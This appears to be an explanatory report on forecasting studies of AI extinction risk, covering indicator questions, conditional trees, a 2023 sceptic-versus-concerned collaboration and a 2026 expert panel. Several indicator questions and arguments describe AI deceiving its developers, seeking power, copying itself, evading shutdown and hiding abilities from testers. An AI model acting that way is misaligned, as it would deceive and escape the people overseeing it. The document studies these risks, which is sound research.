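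The same eight superforecasters answered the main survey in July 2023 and were told to spend about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts also took part, but each answered only three or six randomly chosen questions, so only four to six experts rated each question. The average estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.25% among the superforecasters and 16.8% among the experts. All the experts gave estimates above 1%, while none of the superforecasters did.

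### The main indicators

The table gives three averages for each group: the probability of the event, the relative risk of extinction if it happens, and the percentage of the maximum value of information (VOI). An event counts only if it happens by the date given.

| Event | What would count | Superforecasters: probability; relative risk; % of maximum VOI | Experts: probability; relative risk; % of maximum VOI |
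|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment (2030) | In some country, AI systems cut many people off from their money, a national election, travel, the internet, or certain housing or jobs. For money, the bar is 1% of the population for a year | 16%; 13.4; 3.55% | 37%; 1.9; 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue (2030) | Revenue at least doubles over each two-year period from 2023, according to one of four market research firms | 33%; 2.5; 1.68% | 17%; 1.2; 0.64% |
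| Extinction-level pathogens feasible (2030) | At least 60% of a panel of biologists agree that within 70 years someone could make a pathogen that threatens extinction, and at least 30% agree it could cost under $5 million | 39%; 1.9; 1.37% | 25%; 0.8; 0.18% |
| Deceptive AI (2030) | An inquiry finds that a leading lab's AI may have deceived its developers or deployers, a panel finds that it hid a plan and caused $10,000 of damage, or a leading lab reports deception by one of its best systems | 32%; 3.2; 0.98% | 66%; 1.1; 0.85% |
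| Shutdown after power-seeking (2050) | Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $5 million after it does something like hacking, copying itself, manipulating people or taking over a bank account | 38%; 2.4; 1.59% | 54%; 1.4; 3.00% |
| A million deaths, ineffectual response (2050) | AI kills over a million people within a year without any human in charge intending it, and a panel judges that the world's response cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10% | 6%; 23.2; 6.34% | Not asked |
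| High investment, little safety (2070) | Once total spending on computing for AI reaches $1 trillion, a panel agrees that alignment looks hard and most useful systems would be dangerous, while the US Congress pays AI safety little attention | 38%; 1.3; 0.54% | 19%; 4.2; 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI (2070) | No AI system both passes set tests of knowledge and programming and convinces safety researchers that it is aligned | 34%; 0.8; 0.37% | 46%; 1.5; 14.71% |

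(*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.)

Some of these rows pair a probability with a relative risk that no single person could consistently hold. For example, someone who gives administrative disempowerment a 16% chance can consistently assign it a relative risk of at most 6.25, but the superforecasters' average is 13.4. This doesn't mean any forecaster was inconsistent, because the large update and the high probability came from different people.

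The large update came from the superforecaster described earlier, who gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven gave it an 18% chance on average, but their average relative risk was about 1. Three of them would not change their estimates, and one would lower theirs. Without the outlier, the question's score falls from 3.55% of the maximum to about 0.5%, below the scores for revenue, pathogens and deception. The score for a million deaths with an ineffectual response also depends on one strong opinion.

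McCaslin and colleagues defend using the mean by arguing that an apparent outlier in a tiny sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is reasonable, but a sample of eight is too small to show whether the faction is one in eight or one in a thousand. The outlier's view also wasn't stable. In the screening two months before the main survey, that person's answers gave administrative disempowerment 1.8% of the maximum and the pathogen question 43%. In the main survey, they gave 25% and 1.2%. The writers changed the criteria for the pathogen question in between, but not those for disempowerment.

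For the 2030 questions, the superforecasters' VOI scores in the screening and the main survey were almost uncorrelated (0.03). In the screening, every respondent's answers implied that deep learning revenue would tell them nothing, but in the main survey it ranked second among the 2030 questions. Respondents may have given better answers with 20 minutes of thought than with one. If so, the main survey may be sound even though the screening used to choose its questions was unsound. For the later questions, the correlation was 0.99, but much of that comes from the two highest-scoring questions. Among the rest, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.4.

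After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no difference between any two questions was statistically significant in either group, so the ranking of the questions could easily change with different respondents.

The typical size of the answers is probably a better guide than their order. Among superforecasters, the middle half of the relative risks ran from 1 (no change) to 1.5, both for the 2030 questions and for the later ones. A relative risk of 1.5 would raise an estimate of 0.25% to just under 0.4%. Among experts, the middle half for 2030 ran from 1 to 1.2, and a relative risk of 1.2 would raise an estimate of 17% to about 20%. Most respondents thought that most of these events would leave their estimate of extinction risk roughly unchanged.

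### Where the two groups differed

The pathogen question had the broadest support among superforecasters, even though nobody's answers gave it more than 5.2% of the maximum. Its criteria don't mention AI, and they concern what biologists believe in 2030 about the next 70 years, so the event could happen without anyone being close to making such a pathogen. The researchers suggest that the question scored well because respondents didn't have to agree about whether anybody would want to use one. Five experts rated the same question, and on average they would have lowered their estimates slightly if the event happened. The study does not explain why, and with only five people the result may be due to chance.

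The experts' top question was whether the world would still lack an aligned AGI in 2070. Its score of nearly 15% is very high and didn't depend on any extreme relative risk. The question scored only 0.37% among superforecasters, and a yes would have made them slightly less worried. The wording probably explains much of this difference. The answer is yes if AGI exists but nobody can show that it is aligned, or if nobody has built AGI. McCaslin and colleagues think the superforecasters may have considered the second case more likely. That would explain why a yes would reassure them but alarm the experts.

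A shutdown after power-seeking behaviour is the closest the two groups came to common ground, scoring in the top half for both. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data to check how much the results depended on particular respondents, it scored higher than the superforecasters' other later questions in 87% of comparisons. A possible objection is that the bar is low, since shutting down a $5 million system would count whether it had made a minor hacking attempt or seized weapons. A respondent who imagined the hacking attempt would reasonably update less than one who imagined the seizure of weapons.

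After the study came out, a reader named Will Aldred pointed out that the experts seemed to think extinction more than twice as likely with the administrative disempowerment warning shot as without it. He accepted that a warning shot would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but said it might also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously, which could reduce the risk overall. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that those who did might not expect this sort of event to provoke a useful reaction. In the institute's earlier debate between worried and sceptical forecasters, the worried group would have become less worried after a series of escalating incidents that killed many people. Many of the debate's participants were also among the experts in this study.

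The condition that the writers removed seems relevant. The expert who thought of the event had specified an inadequate response, but the experts who rated the finished question had to imagine the response themselves. Someone who imagined little or no response would give a very different number from someone who imagined a treaty.

### Events by 2030 told the experts much less

Based on the experts' answers, questions with 2030 deadlines averaged 0.63% of the maximum VOI, compared with 5.9% for those with deadlines from 2040 to 2070. Unlike the differences between individual questions, this difference was statistically significant (p = .043), and it persisted when the researchers removed any single question or respondent. The superforecasters' averages were similar, at 1.2% and 1.5%.

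The people most worried about extinction expect to learn about a tenth as much from the events of this decade as from those of later decades. That makes sense if they think the danger comes from systems much more capable than any that will exist by 2030, because failures in weaker systems would then be little evidence of whether anyone can control the stronger ones.

But the screening may have exaggerated the gap. The stand-ins chose badly for 2030 but moderately well for the later dates, so the experts may have seen some of the worst 2030 questions and some of the best later ones. The automated purchasing question suggests this happened, because the researchers thought it would probably be a poor indicator, yet it did better than nearly everything the stand-ins had picked for 2030. Better indicators for 2030 could narrow the tenfold gap, though it could shrink considerably and still be large.

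### One complete tree

A *conditional tree* starts from today's estimate of the risk and splits at each event into a yes branch and a no branch. Each branch has a probability, and each path ends in a new estimate. In early 2024, seven superforecasters answered the researchers' follow-up survey on combinations of four events, and the researchers built a conditional tree from the answers.

The simplified version starts with a 0.94% probability of extinction from AI by 2100 and uses two of the events. The first is whether biologists judge extinction-level pathogens feasible by 2030, and the second is whether AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world responds ineffectually. The estimate would rise to 6.21% if both happened (a 2.82% chance) and roughly halve if neither did.

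The full tree adds administrative disempowerment and a shutdown after power-seeking. If all four events happened, the superforecasters' average estimate would be 10.7 times as high, at about 10%, which is still below the experts' current average. If none happened, it would be 0.3 times as high, or about 0.3%.

Most of the superforecasters' risk in the tree comes from futures where the pathogen and mass-death warnings don't both occur. They give a 2.82% chance that both occur and put the risk at 6.21% if that happens. Multiplying the two gives about 0.18 percentage points, less than a fifth of the 0.94% total. Not seeing both warnings would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

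One superforecaster again had a large influence on the group's average, which rose from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94%. Much of the rise came from this person's change from 1% to 4.2%. In a group of seven, an estimate of 4.2% alone adds 0.6 percentage points to the average.

The experts didn't rate combinations of questions, which would have taken too much of their time, so a true tree can't be built from their answers. McCaslin and colleagues show three of the questions side by side, applying each average relative risk to the group's starting estimate of 17%. Administrative disempowerment by 2030 would raise that estimate to about 32%. If no developer had tried to shut down a power-seeking system by 2050, it would fall to about 10%. Different experts answered different questions, so these figures are a rough illustration and don't describe any one person's beliefs.

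### Were these better than ordinary forecasting questions?

Interviews, question writing and long surveys are expensive, and forecasting websites already have hundreds of questions about AI. The researchers therefore compared 13 of their own questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, two sites where the public forecasts future events. They chose the ten public questions mainly by how many people had taken part. The superforecasters rated both sets.

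Nine of the study's 13 questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the study's questions were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but this difference was not statistically significant. The highest-scoring popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce by mid-2027 that it had solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, reached 0.28% of the maximum. Two others, on whether a language model would beat a top grandmaster at chess and whether AI could generate a high-quality, full-length film from a prompt, scored practically zero.

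The result for 2030 doesn't depend on the outlier's answer about administrative disempowerment. If that question scored 0.5% instead of 3.55%, the average for the study's 2030 questions would fall from about 1.2% to 0.8%, still several times the popular questions' 0.12%.

The comparison also favored the study's questions because most of them had already passed a screening that included the same superforecasters, while the popular questions were chosen only for their popularity. Two of the study's questions were picked at random from the bottom half of the screening, and they scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the popular ones. So interviews alone may not produce better questions, but interviewing people, writing many questions and discarding most of them probably does. The websites were also not trying to find good indicators of extinction, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, and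 people forecast events such as a computer winning at chess because they want to know the outcome.

The judges were also all sceptics. The experts rated only two of the popular questions, but they gave a high rating to the one about whether, before 2040, a machine would outscore at least two of three graduate students in an exam set by expert interviewers. It reached 4.19% of the experts' maximum, ahead of three of the study's own later questions, while the superforecasters gave it 0.14%. Questions about AI capabilities and investment are especially common on the websites. If worried experts had judged all ten popular questions, the gap might have been smaller.

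The experts raised subjects that few of the websites' questions covered. Fifteen of the 21 experts named something to do with alignment among the best warning signs. Alignment accounted for 20% of the topic labels that the researchers gave their own questions, compared with 12% for the 265 AI questions they had collected from websites. Harms caused by AI accounted for 20% and 7%. One member of the team judged that the websites' questions fully or mostly covered only two of 31 ideas the experts had about alignment.

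### Beyond the original nineteen

Nineteen people supplied all the ratings. In August 2024, McCaslin and colleagues put the extinction question and four of the indicators on Metaculus to get forecasts from a wider public. On the extinction question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), 76 people forecast, and the community estimate was 2%. This was between the estimates of the two groups in the study, but much closer to that of the superforecasters.

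Fewer people forecast the indicators. Sixteen people answered Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, and their estimate of 7.9% was half the superforecasters' average and about a fifth of the experts'. Twenty-nine people answered Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two years?* (2024) and estimated 40%, higher than either group's estimate. Twelve people answered Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* and estimated 70%, also higher than both groups' estimates. These forecasters had more recent news than the people surveyed in 2023, so the differences don't show whose judgment was better.

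The public versions add almost no information about how much each event would change an estimate of extinction, which matters more here than how likely the event is. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* gave probabilities of extinction with and without each indicator, but only two people had traded on it.

Every sceptic in the original groups was a superforecaster and every worried participant was an expert, so when the two groups valued different events, the cause could have been their level of worry, their professional training, their skill at forecasting or the people they talk to. The Forecasting Research Institute had found a similar split in its earlier debate, where sceptics put more weight on lethal technologies and demonstrated harms, and worried participants put more on alignment. But all eight superforecasters had also taken part in that debate, and the researchers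 had recruited the experts from its list of candidates, so the two studies may agree only because the same people still held the same opinions.

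## Can near-term events settle the dispute between the worried and the sceptical?

According to Astral Codex Ten, the organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and discussion would bring the two groups to a shared answer. The plan didn't work. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

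Some readers thought the debate had been too shallow. Astral Codex Ten suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also discussing a dozen other questions. One participant said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their views. Rosenberg and colleagues published the full account in March 2024, and a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The long-run question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a broader outcome than extinction.

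### Eight weeks of argument

The study had 22 participants. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study.

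The sceptics started with a reading list on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for indicators together. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

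The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall was due to the sceptics. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously in the weeks after the release of GPT-4.

Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. One of the five had told a colleague that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that this made their current estimate too low, and multiplied it by ten. (It was still only 0.00001%.)

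Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. One notable exception, which a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out, was that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Some participants also said their opponents had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer to reach.

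### What each side was watching for

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for indicators. The organisers turned the most promising into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one had a deadline around 2030.

The table gives the main ones, and each figure in it is a separate median. For comparison, the starting medians were 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the sceptics.

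| Event by 2030 | Concerned: probability; risk if it happens; % of maximum VOI | Sceptics: probability; risk if it happens; % of maximum VOI |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk | 20%; 6%; 2.43% | 3%; 0.10%; 0.00% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other, for at least a year | 11.5%; 40%; 2.04% | 2%; 0.20%; 0.00% |
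| Experts chosen by the concerned side agree that alignment has a solution in principle | 5%; 2%; 1.51% | 5%; 0.10%; 0.01% |
| An independent evaluator finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%; 25%; 1.35% | 1%; 1.00%; 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 30%; 28%; 0.43% | 5%; 1.00%; 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters expect a technology capable of causing extinction to exist by 2100 | 40%; 25%; 0.00% | 20%; 0.75%; 0.45% |
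| AI deliberately sways a democratic election without human direction | 2%; 20%; 0.09% | 0.3%; 1.00%; 0.03% |

For each side, the most informative event was a change of mind among people like themselves. The median sceptic would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers. One sceptic explained that if those researchers' reasoning wasn't persuasive now, there was little reason to follow it later. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants assumed that if people whose judgement they trusted became worried, something worrying had probably happened. That is sensible, but it makes for a disappointing indicator, because it leaves open what the worrying event would be.

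Rosenberg and colleagues say the two lists of top indicators don't otherwise overlap. This is true of their ranking by raw VOI, but when indicators are ranked by VOI as a percentage of the maximum, the independent evaluation comes second for the sceptics and is also among the concerned group's best.

Several popular topics were no use as indicators. The median person on each side would learn nothing from whether US economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, or whether the US government required testing of AI systems before release. Some participants remarked that growth had been similar in the late 1990s without AI.

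### The best question closes a twentieth of the gap

The independent evaluation was also the event most likely to bring the two sides together. The question names METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests whether leading AI models could be dangerous, but a similar group would also count. The evaluator would have to conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources effectively, and avoid being switched off "in the wild". This was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

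The typical pair, by value of discrimination, was a sceptic whom the study calls Blake, at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael, at 22.9%. If the evaluator found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to 0.22%, so they would be further apart than before. If it didn't, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would barely move. Both thought the second result more likely, so on average they expected to end up closer, by 5.35% on the study's measure of disagreement. In plain percentage points, the expected gap shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7. (Rosenberg and colleagues also give a fall of 1.2 points, which comes from applying the 5.35% directly to the gap.)

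The best near-term question was expected to remove only about a twentieth of the disagreement, mostly because the worried would lower their risk estimates slightly if the event didn't happen.

In principle, an indicator can do far better than this. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob, who put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and 40%. Both think catastrophe is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't, but Bob thinks the growth is far more probable. Once 2030 arrives, they will know which of them was wrong about the growth and have almost nothing left to argue about. Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree about what the evaluator's finding would mean. They gave it fairly similar chances, 15% and 31.5%, but even if they both saw it happen, Yael's estimate of the risk would be well over a hundred times Blake's.

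People disagreed about this within each side too. A concerned participant called Ume would drop from 60% to 3% if the evaluator found these abilities. Ume reasoned that a dangerous system clever enough to escape would also be clever enough to hide that ability, so a system that openly showed its abilities to testers was probably aligned. A sceptic called Kim would rise from 0.02% to 5%, because an AI that could spread like a virus would be frightening even if most other AIs were safe. Ume's and Kim's estimates would end up close together, unlike those of most pairs.

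Some events would widen the disagreement. Both sides thought the five alignment researchers would probably not become less worried. If they did not, concerned participants would raise their estimates of the risk while sceptics would barely change theirs, and the typical pair's expected disagreement would grow by about 10%.

The one indicator with a later deadline was whether world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. It was more informative to the concerned group than any other indicator, but it did no better at closing the gap. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, with no overlap between the two groups. But ten people thought such growth would mean more risk, eight thought it would mean less, and four saw no connection. Some took it as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and others as a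 sign that people had learned to control powerful AI.

The figure of a twentieth applies to one question at a time. Nobody asked the participants how they would respond if several of these events happened together, which might change their views much more. Better questions may also exist. Still, people were paid to search for such questions for eight weeks, so it seems fair to conclude that most of the disagreement is about things that events before 2030 won't test.

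### Where the rest of the disagreement lies

Much of the dispute is about what goals AI systems will have. The two sides gave almost the same probability (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics) that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. Their probabilities that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction by then differed by a factor of about 18 (0.5% and 0.03%), but their probabilities that an AI would intentionally cause extinction differed by a factor of hundreds (12% and roughly 0.02%).

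The concerned participants expected that an AI pursuing almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off, and that people would become obstacles or casualties. They also thought nobody knew how to prevent this. The sceptics agreed that this was possible but argued that hostile goals are a small part of the goals an AI could have, that violence and deception have drawbacks, and that a system trained on human data might well pick up human values.

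The two sides also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics thought a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag behind software. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

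Many sceptics assumed that if an AI caused visible harm, people would respond by stopping it. Participants who were more concerned thought that competition between companies and countries would hinder that response.

The two sides seem to start from opposite defaults. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and get a small chance of extinction, while the worried do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive and get a small chance of survival. Sceptics look at how slowly the world usually changes, and the worried look at how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

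*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann that rational people can't disagree if they share the same starting probabilities, all know each other's current estimates, and know each other to be rational. These participants had seen each other's estimates and still disagreed, so either their starting assumptions differed or somebody was less than rational (or didn't trust the others to be rational), but we can't determine which from the theorem.

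Rosenberg and colleagues lean towards explaining the disagreement as a difference in worldview. They say the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. A reader of the institute's summary objected that this is a worldview only if the concerned group reasons that way about other subjects too. If they do it only for AI, it may be special pleading. Another reader suggested that the concerned group has to rely on such arguments, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why history is a bad guide. The study didn't test how participants reason about other subjects, so the worldview explanation is still a plausible guess.

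### A thousand years instead of seventy-seven

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in well-being to below 4 out of 10 in the median country, where it was then about 5.7.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
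|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome over a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. As 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* points out, this is a sign that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe. But the 30% includes outcomes that nearly everyone would survive, so it isn't the sceptics' estimate of extinction risk. Nobody asked about extinction alone over that period.

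The agreement has two sources, the wider set of outcomes and the longer period, and their relative importance depends on whether the gap is measured in ratios or percentage points. At the end of the study, the groups' estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Adding the milder outcomes, with the same deadline, brings the estimates to within a factor of five, so the wider definition accounts for most of the narrowing in ratios. In percentage points, the wider definition increases the gap from about 20 to 27, and extending the period to a thousand years then reduces it to 10.

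But timing matters a good deal. About four-fifths of the risk the sceptics foresee falls after 2100, compared with a tenth for the concerned group. A deadline of 2100 therefore makes part of their disagreement about when the danger will come look like a disagreement about whether it will come at all. The difference in timing also helps explain why near-term indicators do so little to settle the dispute. Someone who expects the danger in the 2200s would also expect a quiet 2030, and an alarming 2030 would matter to them mainly if it suggested the danger was coming early.

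The dispute may also matter less for policy than the difference in estimates would lead readers to expect. Several sceptics called their own estimates worryingly high. Blake thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

### Objections to the study

Each side had only eleven people, and the organisers picked them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure opinion in general. Choosing opponents is reasonable for testing whether they can be reconciled, and the organisers kept the groups small so that people would engage deeply. The rankings are a bigger problem. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled their data, only a few questions reliably kept their places, including the concerned group's top few, and most of the sceptics' ranking was noise.

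Some people also criticised the wording of the indicators. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the forum LessWrong thought that, on one reading, part of the evaluation question was much harder than the rest, since leading models run on specialised hardware and the task would take a team of human engineers. Some sceptics had the opposite worry, that an evaluator might find the abilities in a weak form that technically counted. As with the question about shutting down a power-seeking AI, people may have been picturing different events, and so may disagree less than their answers suggest. More precise criteria would help, though Rosenberg and colleagues doubt this would remove the problem entirely.

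Social pressure could also keep people from changing their minds. One of the institute's readers argued that the worried feel it more because, if they are right, they may be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster loses little by moving from 0.1% to 2%. But superforecasters also have peers, whose opinion was their most informative indicator. The study does not separate loyalty to peers from honest trust in their judgement.

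It would be a mistake to read too much into the lack of movement. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Many of those scholars had new experimental results to discuss, whereas the participants in 2023 had mostly each other's arguments. Some of the 2023 participants did change their views substantially after seeing the reaction to GPT-4. Yet the concerned group had said that even substantial US regulation of AI would change their estimates only slightly, so their answers about future events may have understated how much those events would change their views.

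## How much does faster AI progress by 2030 raise the estimated risk?

The indicators in the 2023 studies were mostly single events, and most participants thought that few of these would change the risk much. The overall speed of AI progress is a broader indicator, because it affects how soon dangerous systems could exist and how long people have to prepare for them. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a large panel how likely AI would be to cause a global catastrophe if progress up to 2030 was slow or if it was rapid. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress.

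### The panel and its scenarios

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that has answered regular surveys about AI since June 2025. The panel consists of 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The researchers looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take the surveys.

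The panel is far larger than the group of nineteen who rated the indicators in *Conditional Trees*, and the researchers recruited its experts for their standing in their fields rather than their views on AI risk. But its members give each question much less thought. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, which had 18 questions in total, while the median sceptic in the 2023 debate spent 80 hours on one dispute.

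Several of the surveys use the same three scenarios for what AI can do at the end of 2030, whether or not many people use it. A task counts only if an AI system can do it roughly as reliably as a human professional, at the same cost or less.

- In the *slow* scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely solves hard research problems. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher, though slowly and with some help.
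- In the *rapid* scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. It writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself.
- The *moderate* scenario lies between them.

Panellists choose the scenario that matches the world best, so "slow" also covers a future in which AI hardly improves at all.

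### What the panel forecast in 2026

The ninth survey (Wave 9) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and covered AI-related global catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute published the experts' medians for the slow and rapid scenarios. The medians without any scenario appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article about the survey.

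| Median probability of an AI-related global catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no scenario given | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

According to Insider.gr, both groups roughly doubled their estimates when they assumed rapid progress. That would put the superforecasters' estimate at about 5% by 2100.

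The institute's headline finding is that a catastrophe is about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. This holds for both 2050 and 2100. For 2030 the factor is more than twelve, though both probabilities are small. Compared with the experts' estimate when no scenario is given, rapid progress only doubles the risk for 2100, so somebody who starts at 5% and learns that progress was rapid would go to 10%, not 25%.

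In the rapid scenario, AI catches up with the best humans by 2030, and about nine of the ten percentage points of risk by 2100 fall after that year. The median expert therefore doesn't expect a catastrophe to follow immediately, and would have some time to see how things were going.

Some of the increase could come from people counting more catastrophes as "AI-related", but most of it seems to be additional risk. Some panellists wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that one without it is hard to imagine. If AI runs everything by 2030, people might count a nuclear war as AI-related when they otherwise would not. But relabelling alone would leave the total risk unchanged, and the total seems to rise. With rapid progress, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. With slow progress, experts attribute roughly 30% of the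 total to AI, so an AI-related risk of 2% implies a total of about 7%. This calculation is rough because the institute's 30% is a median of individual ratios.

The pace of AI progress makes less difference to forecasts of cybercrime losses, a harm that will be measured soon. Experts expect Americans to report $46 billion in losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. So the two scenarios differ mostly in the risk of events much worse than any harm that people can measure in the next few years.

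*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports a separate set of forecasts, made by AI systems in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. They put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The panel's medians fall below both limits, but the limits are loose, so the agreement isn't strong evidence for either set of forecasts.

### A worked example

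Suppose that progress can only be slow or rapid, and that someone accepts the experts' medians for 2100. If they think rapid progress is 25% likely, their overall estimate is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

If news about AI raises their probability of rapid progress to 50%, the estimate becomes

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%

Doubling the chance of rapid progress raises the estimated risk of a catastrophe by half. Each ten percentage points of probability moved from slow to rapid progress add 0.8 percentage points of risk, and certainty of rapid progress would bring the estimate to only 10%.

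The example is too simple in several ways. For one, it leaves out the moderate scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the experts' median risk estimates with no scenario given would imply a 24% chance of rapid progress using the 2030 figures, 25% using the 2050 figures and 38% using the 2100 figures, and one person can't consistently hold all three. With a moderate scenario included, someone could consistently hold every expert median in the table if they gave slow, moderate and rapid progress chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, and put the risk under moderate progress at about 0.15% by 2030, 1.4% by 2050 and 4.8% by 2100. For this person, moving 25 percentage points of probability to the rapid scenario would add 2 points of risk if they all came from the slow scenario, but only 1.3 if they came from the moderate one.

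A panel's medians also can't be combined like one person's probabilities, because the panellist in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. For example, three panellists might put the risk at 0%, 2% and 4% under slow progress, and at 10%, 2% and 40% under rapid progress. The medians are 2% and 10%, the same as the real panel's. If all three think rapid progress is 25% likely, their overall estimates are 2.5%, 2% and 13%. The median of these is 2.5%, but weighting the two medians by the same probabilities gives 4%.

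The figures also don't show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw of conditional forecasts. A world with rapid progress by 2030 would probably also have fierce competition and weak regulation, which might be dangerous however fast AI progresses.

### From catastrophe to extinction

Multiplying the panel's figures by the chance that such a catastrophe would go on to kill everyone gives a risk of extinction.

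The 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of that chance. The AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was about 18% of theirs. Superforecasters thought catastrophes in general were less likely to end in extinction, putting catastrophe from any cause at 9% and extinction from any cause at 1%, a ratio of 11%, according to the copy of the tournament's summary on Longterm Wiki. Astral Codex Ten suggests one reason people might single out AI is that it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

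With a ratio of one quarter, the worked example's rise from 4% to 6% becomes a rise from 1% to 1.5% for extinction. The panel's 2% and 10% become 0.5% and 2.5%.

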